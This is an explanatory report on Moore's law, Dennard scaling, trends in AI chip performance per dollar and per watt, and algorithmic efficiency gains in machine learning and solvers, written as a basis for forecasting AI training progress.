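# Moore's law and algorithmic efficiency as guides to future progress in AI learning

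## What Moore's law says and how a trend becomes a forecast

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965 as a ten-year forecast for his industry. People have since used the name for almost any steady exponential growth in computing. Researchers have also measured exponential trends in how much computation developers use to train AI systems and how efficiently they use it. Many forecasts of AI extend these trends several years ahead.

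A forecaster can extend such a trend simply by measuring how long a quantity took to double in the past and assuming it will keep doubling at that pace. The hard part is knowing exactly what has been doubling, and why. Moore's law is a useful example because Moore made his forecast twice and explained his reasoning both times.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor when the magazine *Electronics* asked him what would happen to semiconductor components over the next ten years. Integrated circuits were new, expensive and sold mostly to the military. Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that they would become the cheap way to build electronics. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it carries five components or ten, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But every addition raises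 the chance that a defect ruins the chip, and past a certain point these losses outweigh the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number of components per chip, which changes from year to year. Moore put that number at 50 for 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

The last figure came from a line on a graph with a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast, Moore drew the line through five points. The first was a single transistor from 1959. The last, Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40*, was a circuit of about sixty components in Fairchild's laboratory. Starting with one component in 1959 and doubling every year gives 2⁶ = 64 in 1965 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975. Moore was thus predicting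 a further thousandfold increase from six years of data, and he later wrote that he had never expected the extrapolation to be very precise.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had grown roughly as he had predicted, and broke the growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together, these account for a 640-fold increase out of a total of about 65,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that put components where earlier chips had insulation, wiring or empty space. This source of growth was nearly exhausted, because the active parts already sat side by side in the newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices. Moore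 thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The new slope was about right, if anything slightly too cautious. A 640-fold increase over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* (2005) gives 21 months as the average since 1975. Moore was wrong about the timing, because he expected the old pace to last another five years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) blamed this on "too much information": he knew that Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way. Those memories turned out to lose bits when particles from their own packaging struck them. Intel never brought the larger ones to market, and the slope changed at once.

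Whether the 1965 forecast was accurate is disputed. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher on the information society, holds that it was wrong. His 2002 article, *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the chip Moore used in 1975 to vindicate the forecast stored 16,384 bits, appeared on his graph at about 32,000 components, and entered his calculation as if it had 64,000. But an error of a factor of two is small in a thousandfold prediction, since it means nine doublings in the decade instead of the ten Moore predicted. Tuomi's more serious objection is that Moore was forecasting the chip with the cheapest components in 1965 but plotting the most complex chip on the market in 1975. Moore had argued in his 1995 paper that costs rise so steeply beyond the cheapest point that the two could not be far apart. But Tuomi notes that in a graph Moore himself published in 1979, most of Intel's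 chips were between ten and a thousand times below the limit. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) concludes that there have been several successive laws, each adjusted to the industry of its day, and that these adjustments make the law look so accurate in hindsight.

### Transistor counts, speed, energy and price

The most widely quoted version of the law has a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore said in an interview quoted by Tuomi, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." In another interview, with Engineer Live, he credited the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was describing computing power. House reasoned that chips were gaining transistors and also running at higher clock speeds, so their performance should double sooner than their transistor count.

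Tuomi traced how writers then widened the claim, applying it first to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing. Each step adds an assumption. Processing power depends on what the transistors do. When Intel brought out a second version of its 300 MHz Celeron processor in 1998, the transistor count rose from 7.5 million to 19 million within months, but all the added transistors were memory. A whole computer also contains disks, displays and software, which improve at their own rates. The price of computing depends on competition and demand as well as on engineering.

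People had a physical reason to conflate these quantities. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area, and in his 1995 paper he described miniaturisation as an exception to Murphy's law, since speed, power consumption, reliability and cost all improved at once. While that lasted, transistor count was a fair proxy for the rest. The link between smaller transistors and lower power per transistor broke down in the mid-2000s, so forecasters have since had to measure each quantity separately. Price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys, matters most for AI.

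### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some authors state growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor, and the two are easy to convert. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/T).

In the other direction, a quantity that grows g-fold a year doubles every 12 / log₂(g) months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
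| 24 months | 1.41x | 5.7x |
| 16 months | 1.68x | 13x |
| 12 months | 2x | 32x |
| 8 months | 2.83x | 181x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 100,000x |

A third convention is to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a statistics page from a research organisation that tracks the field, gives the growth in the computation used to train leading language models in all three forms: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

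Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in transistor counts over a few decades. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors. Tuomi calculated what the popular versions of the law would imply for 2000: about 1.5 billion transistors if the count doubled every 18 months, and about 52 million if it doubled every 24 months. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million. Even the two-year rule fits mainly because it is measured between the two ends of the series. In between, Tuomi found periods in which the doubling time for Intel's processors was 22, 33 and 54 months, so a forecast would have depended a good deal on which years the forecaster looked at.

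### Training and its measures

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model does well on its training examples. Researchers count the arithmetic involved in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Multiplying two numbers with decimal places, for example, is one FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 16,000 years to do this, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

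Training a language model has two main phases. In the first, a long phase called pre-training, the model learns to predict text using a vast general collection. In post-training, developers adapt the model to particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what worked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training. This matters for forecasts because most estimates of progress in training methods are based on pre-training, which has far more public data.

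Better methods and better data let a developer reach a fixed level of performance with less training compute. This is usually called an increase in algorithmic efficiency. The name is a little misleading because the usual measurements also include gains from better data. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed. If an old method takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given test score and a new one takes 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 4.

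A developer can also use the same gain to get a better model from the same amount of compute. Training with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the new method produces a model that would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old one. The second figure is the run's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter shows this on a graph of capability against training compute, where an improvement moves the whole line to the left. This assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run, and a factor measured on small models will be too low for large ones.

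### The product behind the forecasts

Most trend forecasts of AI rest on one equation, whether or not their authors write it down:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Training compute is spending multiplied by computation per dollar. Spending is what the developer pays for the computation in a training run, and computation per dollar is the number of FLOP each dollar buys. The equation is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in how fast each factor grows.

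Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5x a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. The product is about 5.2x, close to the 5x a year it reports for training compute. This check is rough, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and chips are only part of the cost of a training run. If algorithmic efficiency also grows 3x a year, a figure that several analyses have assumed and that the Epoch AI essay describes as too low, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year, doubling about every three months. The 5x already includes both the extra spending and the better chips, so multiplying by 1.49 again would count the chips twice and give 22x.

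Moore's law affects only the middle term of this product, and only indirectly, because smaller transistors lower the price of computation. Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, which no engineering law governs.

Errors in the growth rate also compound, so a narrow range of rates can produce a wide range of forecasts. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the yearly growth in training compute. Over five years, the lower rate produces about a thousandfold increase and the higher rate nearly an eight-thousandfold increase, and that range excludes any uncertainty about algorithms.

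Multiplying separate forecasts can still be useful, because it can expose inconsistencies between them. Moore describes a 1964 industry panel at which one executive predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year within about a decade. A second predicted that a single silicon wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these predictions implied that the whole industry would make 3,000 wafers a year, for a total of $30,000. Moore had thought the first prediction the most perceptive and the second ridiculous. The second came true, the third was close after adjusting for inflation and larger wafers, and the first was far too low.

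### Diminishing returns

Effective compute is still an input. To get from there to a statement about how good a model will be, forecasters use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of training runs of different sizes. In its simplest form it is a power law:

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−α).

Here C is the training compute, and L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

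Because the exponent α is small, returns diminish steeply. If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase requires ten times as much compute for a slightly smaller improvement, because it cuts 11% of what remains. Halving the removable error requires 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

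Twenty doublings would take forty years at the pace of Moore's law, a little under nine years at 5x a year, and about five years at 15x a year. Exponential growth in the input can therefore offset diminishing returns and produce steady progress. The calculation treats a gain in efficiency as exactly equivalent to more compute, and assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than those researchers used to fit it. It also forecasts prediction error rather than which tasks the model can do.

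### Three meanings of "learning faster"

When people say that AI systems will learn faster, they may mean that a system will need less computation, fewer examples, or fewer days to reach a given level of performance. One of these can improve while another gets worse. For example, a developer may find that a smaller model trained on more text reaches the same score with fewer FLOP, so learning takes less computation but more data. Training time also depends heavily on how many chips run in parallel. Ideally, doubling the number of chips halves the time a training run takes, without making the system any better at learning.

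The trends in this field mostly measure the first of the three, computation. Algorithmic efficiency is defined in terms of computation, so it can rise a great deal while a model still needs vastly more text than any person reads in a lifetime. Epoch AI found that the elapsed time developers spend training their leading language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, because they have used better methods and chips to train larger models rather than to finish sooner.

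## The hardware trend and the chips that train AI

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors also made chips faster and more energy-efficient, a relationship called Dennard scaling. It ended in about 2005. Transistor counts have kept growing since then, but chips no longer automatically become faster and more efficient as a result. The makers of AI chips have found other ways to improve them, several of which work only once.

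### What shrinking a transistor used to do

In a modern chip, current flows through a transistor when the voltage on an electrode called the gate passes a certain threshold. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the current-carrying silicon underneath. Dennard proposed dividing the voltage and every length in the device by the same factor k. The electric field inside, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one.

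The other changes follow from this. Area is length times width, so it falls to 1/k². The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k. Charge is capacitance times voltage and falls to 1/k², while the current that moves it falls only to 1/k. The transistor therefore switches in 1/k of the time, and the chip's clock can run k times as fast. The power a transistor uses is

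power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

which becomes (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Power per transistor falls exactly as fast as area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before.

| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 1/k² | about half |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71x |
| Clock speed | k | 1.4x |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | about half |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |
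| Energy per switching operation | 1/k³ | 0.36x |

Lowering the voltage was the first part of the recipe to fail. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering its threshold voltage by about a tenth of a volt makes the leak roughly ten times larger. For decades engineers could ignore this because the leak started out tiny. By the early 2000s leakage accounted for a serious share of a chip's power use, so they could no longer lower the threshold voltage much, or the supply voltage with it.

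If the voltage stays fixed while lengths shrink by a factor of k, a transistor running at the same clock speed uses 1/k of the power but takes up 1/k² of the area, so heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k. If designers also raise the clock speed by a factor of k, the heat per square millimetre rises by k², which means it doubles when k is 1.4. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of this problem. Clock speeds have since stayed at around 4 to 6 GHz, and manufacturers have used their extra transistors to add more processor cores working in parallel.

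The break also shows in energy efficiency. Jonathan Koomey found in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Ideal Dennard scaling would give a similar rate, with energy per operation halving every 16 months if k is √2 and a new generation arrives every two years. But Koomey's series begins before the type of transistor Dennard described existed, so Dennard scaling can explain only part of the trend.

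In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, efficiency improves 83-fold at the old rate and about 14-fold at the new one. Even with half a century of unusually regular data, a forecaster who extrapolated the old rate in 2000 would have overestimated the efficiency of computers in 2010 by a factor of nearly six.

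### Inventions, factories and a shared roadmap

Moore's law outlived Dennard scaling because engineers kept changing the transistor. In 2007 Intel replaced the usual insulator, by then only a few atoms thick, with a hafnium compound that leaked less. A few years later it turned the channel that carries the current into an upright fin, so that the gate could surround the channel on three sides and shut off the current more completely. In the newest designs the gate surrounds the channel entirely. Each of these inventions overcame a particular obstacle, and nobody could have predicted them from the trend line.

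Chips also cost more and more to put into production. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Costs seem to have levelled off for a while in the late 1990s, but by 2015 a new plant cost about $14 billion. Transistors can in principle still get cheaper. If a factory makes the same number of chips and each carries four times as many transistors after four years, a doubling of the factory's cost still halves the factory cost per transistor. But only companies with enormous sales can pay for such a plant, and few remain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

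Factories also depend on many suppliers being ready at the same time. A company developing a printing machine must begin years before any factory can use it, and the machine is of little use if the matching chemicals and design software are late. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published a joint roadmap, which became international in 1998. It took the pace of Moore's law as its starting point and set out year by year what each part of the process would have to achieve, including requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers that fell behind the schedule risked losing orders, and those that ran far ahead might find no customers, so the forecast helped to coordinate the investment needed to fulfil it.

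It is hard to say how much of the trend this explains. Transistor counts had followed Moore's revised forecast for more than fifteen years before the first roadmap appeared, so the roadmap cannot be the main cause, though companies may already have been treating the forecast as an informal target. Planning also could not overcome physical limits, which forced Intel to abandon its plan to keep raising clock speeds.

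Still, the roadmap gives a reason to trust Moore's law that does not apply to most other trends in AI. No industry body sets a yearly target for algorithmic efficiency, and no supplier loses an order because researchers improved it less than they might have. Competition strongly motivates researchers to improve their methods, but it does not set a rate. After a slow year, nothing in particular makes algorithmic progress catch up with its earlier trend. Progress can also speed up, whereas an industry that has planned for a doubling every two years has little reason to deliver one every year. The joint roadmap ended in its old form in 2016, so the transistor trend now depends more on the plans of a few companies.

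### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were designed to calculate many points of an image at once. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and each entry of the result can be calculated separately. A GPU with more transistors can therefore do more multiplications in parallel, even if its clock speed hardly changes.

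*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks down a roughly 5,000-fold increase in the speed of NVIDIA's chips over twelve years. Bill Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist, so these are the company's own figures, and they describe inference (running a finished model) rather than training.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2024 | Factor | Room to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32x | very little |
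| Specialised matrix instructions | 12.5x | very little |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3x | some, slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | uncertain |
| Larger chips | 2x | yes, at extra cost |

The factors multiply to 4,800, and the largest comes from using fewer bits for each number. A computer that uses 16 bits instead of 32 has to store and move half as much, and the circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller. As a rule of thumb, each halving of the bits doubles a chip's speed. By that rule, the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 would make a chip 8 times faster, so Dally evidently credits the smaller circuits with a good deal more. The process is nearly finished, since two more halvings would leave a single bit. Epoch AI judges that chip makers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. Training also tends to need more precision than inference, so developers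 cannot always train in the shortest format a chip offers.

The gain from matrix instructions is also close to its limit, as figures in Dally's slides show. On an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs took about 30 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition themselves took 1.5, so about 95% of the energy went to overhead. A matrix instruction performs many multiplications at once. NVIDIA's first matrix units, introduced in 2017 as Tensor Cores, performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The arithmetic in one matrix instruction takes 110 picojoules, against the same 30 of overhead. Eliminating that overhead entirely would cut energy use only from 140 to 110 picojoules, allowing about 27% more arithmetic for the same energy.

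Skipping zeros, known as sparsity, works when at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. Developers have to prepare a model to fit this pattern, and many calculations don't benefit. In principle a chip could exploit more zeros, but only if models still worked well with that many numbers set to zero.

Chip size is limited by the printing equipment, which can expose only a certain area at once. NVIDIA's B200, released in 2024, gets around this by joining two of the largest possible pieces of silicon so that they operate as one chip. Manufacturers can join more, but each piece costs money and draws power. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the power draw of the most powerful GPU went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. A chip that is twice as fast because it contains twice as much silicon gives the buyer little or no improvement in performance per dollar.

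The remaining part is the manufacturing process, which is the closest to Moore's law. Chip makers name each generation of the process after a length, though the names stopped matching any real dimension long ago. According to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), GPUs moved from 28 nanometres in 2012 to 3 nanometres in 2025, a 2-nanometre process is now available, and manufacturers are planning generations named in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). The same paper concludes that process improvements alone cannot meet the growth in demand for AI computing. By Dally's figures, these improvements doubled performance only once in about seven and a half years.

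This probably understates the contribution of transistor density, because the five factors are not independent. Matrix units take up space, and designers had room for them because each chip generation had more transistors. Dally expects a further tenfold gain from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, but gives no date for it.

### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told an NVIDIA conference that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's law would have produced only a tenfold gain. That is a doubling every 13 months. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with naming the trend after him. Huang's tenfold figure comes from the popular 18-month version of Moore's law; a doubling every two years would give a 5.7-fold gain over the same period.

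NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) extended the claim to a thousandfold gain in ten years, of which the manufacturing process accounted for 2.5x. Dally's figure a year later was a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years, which implies a doubling about every twelve months. Excluding the change in number formats reduces the gain to 150-fold, or a doubling every 20 months. Excluding sparsity as well reduces it to 75-fold, or a doubling every 23 months, which is almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. If the effect of larger chips is also excluded, the doubling time is 27 months.

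The most recent step in Dally's data shows the same pattern more clearly. His chart puts the H100, from 2022, at 4,000 trillion operations per second and the B200 at 20,000 trillion, a fivefold increase. But the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of two. The B200 also contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one, which accounts for another factor of two and leaves an improvement of 25% in two years.

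Del Sozzo and colleagues make a milder version of this criticism. They tracked the theoretical peak speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that, at 16 bits, it grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. They estimate that Huang's law implies a rate nearly twice as high, and they consider it implausible that the number of bits could keep falling.

Even the 62% figure depends on a one-time jump. GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips, then switched to the speed of the matrix units when those arrived in 2017. The moves to 16-bit arithmetic and to matrix units together raised performance about tenfold. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, treated matrix units as a separate gain and found growth of only 36% a year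 at 16 bits. By a rough calculation, the jump explains most of the difference. A tenfold jump in the middle of an eighteen-year series adds about 21% a year to the slope of a fitted line, and 1.36 × 1.21 is about 1.65.

Del Sozzo and colleagues have good reason to include the jump, since buyers did get the faster chips, and their figure describes the past better. Rahman's figure is safer for a forecast unless there is reason to expect another invention as valuable as the matrix unit.

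### Computation per dollar and per watt

Estimates of price-performance differ in the number format, the chips and the years they cover.

| Measure | Source | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar, 32-bit | Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| FLOP/s per dollar, 32-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| FLOP/s per dollar, 16-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
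| Bit-operations/s per dollar | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The two 32-bit estimates agree closely, although one covers 470 GPUs from three manufacturers and the other only NVIDIA's data-centre products. The 16-bit rate is higher but well below the 62% growth in speed, because release prices rose by about 15% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation. Doing so would raise their rates by a few percentage points.

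Buyers gained even more if they also switched to number formats with fewer bits. NVIDIA's GPUs supported 16-bit arithmetic from 2016 and 4-bit arithmetic from 2024. By the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, this made arithmetic four times as fast, a gain of about 19% a year over those eight years. Combined with the 16-bit trend, this gives growth of nearly 70% a year, but only for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers and only until the formats stop shrinking.

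Epoch AI's newest series is meant to remove the effect of shorter number formats. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, so doubling the speed by halving the length leaves the score unchanged. The correction is imperfect for chips designed around the shortest format. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Its score is therefore about 55% higher when it is rated at 4 bits.

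The series also weights each chip by how much customers spent on it, so it reflects what developers paid for computation better than a list of new products does. However, it covers only twelve quarters and essentially one change of generation. Price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then by close to 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. It rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or 40% a year. The line fitted through all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

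The 1.7-year doubling time is not strong evidence that progress has sped up from the older estimate of 2.5 years, which Epoch AI's 2026 overview still gives as the trend since the early 2010s. Over ten years, computation would become 16 times cheaper with a 2.5-year doubling time and 59 times cheaper with a 1.7-year one.

Prices also depend on the seller's profit margin. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. Google designs the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counted what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while the NVIDIA price includes NVIDIA's profit margin. If customers could buy at cost, or if competition cut that margin, the price of computation might fall by as much as it would in two years of ordinary progress, with no change in the technology.

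Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the efficiency of each year's fastest NVIDIA chip rose 55% a year, again at 16 bits and including the jump from matrix units. More recent gains look slower. According to Epoch AI, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year. AI chips have improved faster than computers in general did after 2000, but much of the advantage came from specialisation.

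All these figures describe peak arithmetic speed, which a chip reaches only if its memory can supply numbers fast enough. Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed at which a GPU can read its memory, per dollar, grew by 7.8% a year. If both trends held for a decade, memory speed per dollar would double, while 16-bit arithmetic speed per dollar would grow thirtyfold. Slow memory can limit training too, though less than it limits inference, because training can reuse each number for many calculations.

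Over shorter periods, a forecast can instead be too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, so a forecast based on arithmetic alone would have missed much of the improvement.

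### When demand pushes prices up

The fastest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and exchange data with it very quickly. This is their most expensive component, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI estimates that four designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage the worst he had seen in 25 years in the industry.

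The same companies make memory for phones, cars and game consoles. When AI demand grew, prices rose for the makers of those products too, and kept rising into 2026, even though memory technology was still improving. A price trend can reverse while the technology keeps improving because buyers can increase their orders in months, but factories take years to build.

The effect of scarce memory on AI chip prices is harder to measure. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, so this older chip was still getting cheaper as memory became scarce. But Epoch AI uses a single price for each of the other chips, and its data stop at the end of 2025, so they would not show any rise in 2026.

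If memory made up a third of a chip's cost and memory prices doubled, the chip would cost a third more. At the 16-bit trend of 41% a year, that increase would cancel about ten months of progress in price-performance.

Price-performance trends are also a less certain guide for developers who rent their chips. Most series use purchase prices, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. A rental price includes those costs and the owner's profit, and it can rise with demand even as the chips age.

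## Efficiency gains in conventional software

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as a method for sorting a list or finding the shortest route. One that needs fewer steps saves computing time, but only on the problem it solves, whereas a faster chip speeds up almost every program. Researchers have looked several times for a Moore's law of algorithms. They have found very fast progress on some problems and almost none on others, so no single doubling time describes software as a whole.

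### Six fields of algorithm research

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records of progress from competitions, rating lists and published benchmarks. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

| Field | Measured progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year | nearly all |
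| Game playing: chess | 50 rating points a year | about half |
| Game playing: Go | one handicap stone a year | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
| Operations research (mixed-integer programming) | speed doubled every year | all |
| Machine learning | ever smaller gains in accuracy | not separated |

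Rates of improvement vary widely around the average. Boolean satisfiability programs search for true or false values that make a logical formula true. If they get 15% faster a year, their speed doubles in five years. Grace's detailed results for 189 industrial and handcrafted problems show faster progress, but solving times that fall by 19% a year still double speed only every 3.3 years. Programs for mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem, doubled in speed every year.

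Grace warned that her sample probably overstates algorithmic progress, because people tend to write about the problems on which progress has been fast. She therefore trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards. One researcher's collection, chosen to show how fast satisfiability programs had improved, includes a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a far larger speedup than any in the competition averages.

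The apparent rate of progress also depends on the measure. Raising a program's accuracy from 30% to 31% removes about 1.4% of its errors, while raising it from 90% to 91% removes 10%. Progress in machine learning could therefore look slow in percentage points while errors were falling quickly. This part of Grace's survey is also out of date. It includes an email about the 2012 image-recognition contest, in which a neural network had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 25% for its rivals, but AI Impacts, a research project that republished her findings, cautions that they leave out everything after 2013.

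### Linear programming and the factor of 43 million

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers. It concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities involved, such as the cheapest way for a factory to meet its orders. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. This is an improvement by a factor of roughly 43 million, of which faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, according to the passage as quoted in the blog post *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011).

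That leaves a factor of 43,000 for algorithms, or a doubling every year, while processor speed doubled every 18 months. The 82 years must be an estimate, since no one could have run the program for that long. Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen the example because its speedup was so large.

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading solvers (programs for problems of this kind), measured the contributions of algorithms and hardware more systematically. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster on a set of linear programs, independently of the machine, while machines became about 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 5.28 million times. Algorithms still contributed more than hardware, but only by a factor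 of about two. Grötschel's model gained about 13 times as much from better algorithms as the average in Bixby's set.

Bixby also tested mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many ships to send. He ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems using identical computers, and stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds. For each pair of consecutive versions, he averaged the speedup over the problems that at least one of the two could solve. Multiplying these averages gave a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold.

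Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found an average speedup of only 67.9 (cited in Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*). This implies that speed doubled about every two and a half years instead of every 13 months. Much of the gap probably comes from the time limit. If the new version solves a problem in 30 seconds and the old one is stopped after 30,000, the recorded speedup is 1,000, even if the old version would have needed a century. In Lodi's test the old version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit, so his average is too low. The time limit lowers the result of Bixby's chain of comparisons less, but each comparison uses a different set of problems, so there may be no single set that became 29,000 times faster to solve.

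Progress was also very uneven. The largest step in Bixby's series came in 1998, when a new version was more than ten times as fast as the previous one. Mathematicians had been publishing relevant ideas for about thirty years, but commercial solvers used almost none of them until CPLEX's developers set out to include as many as they could. A forecaster could not have predicted this jump from the trend in solvers up to the early 1990s, though a survey of unused ideas might have helped.

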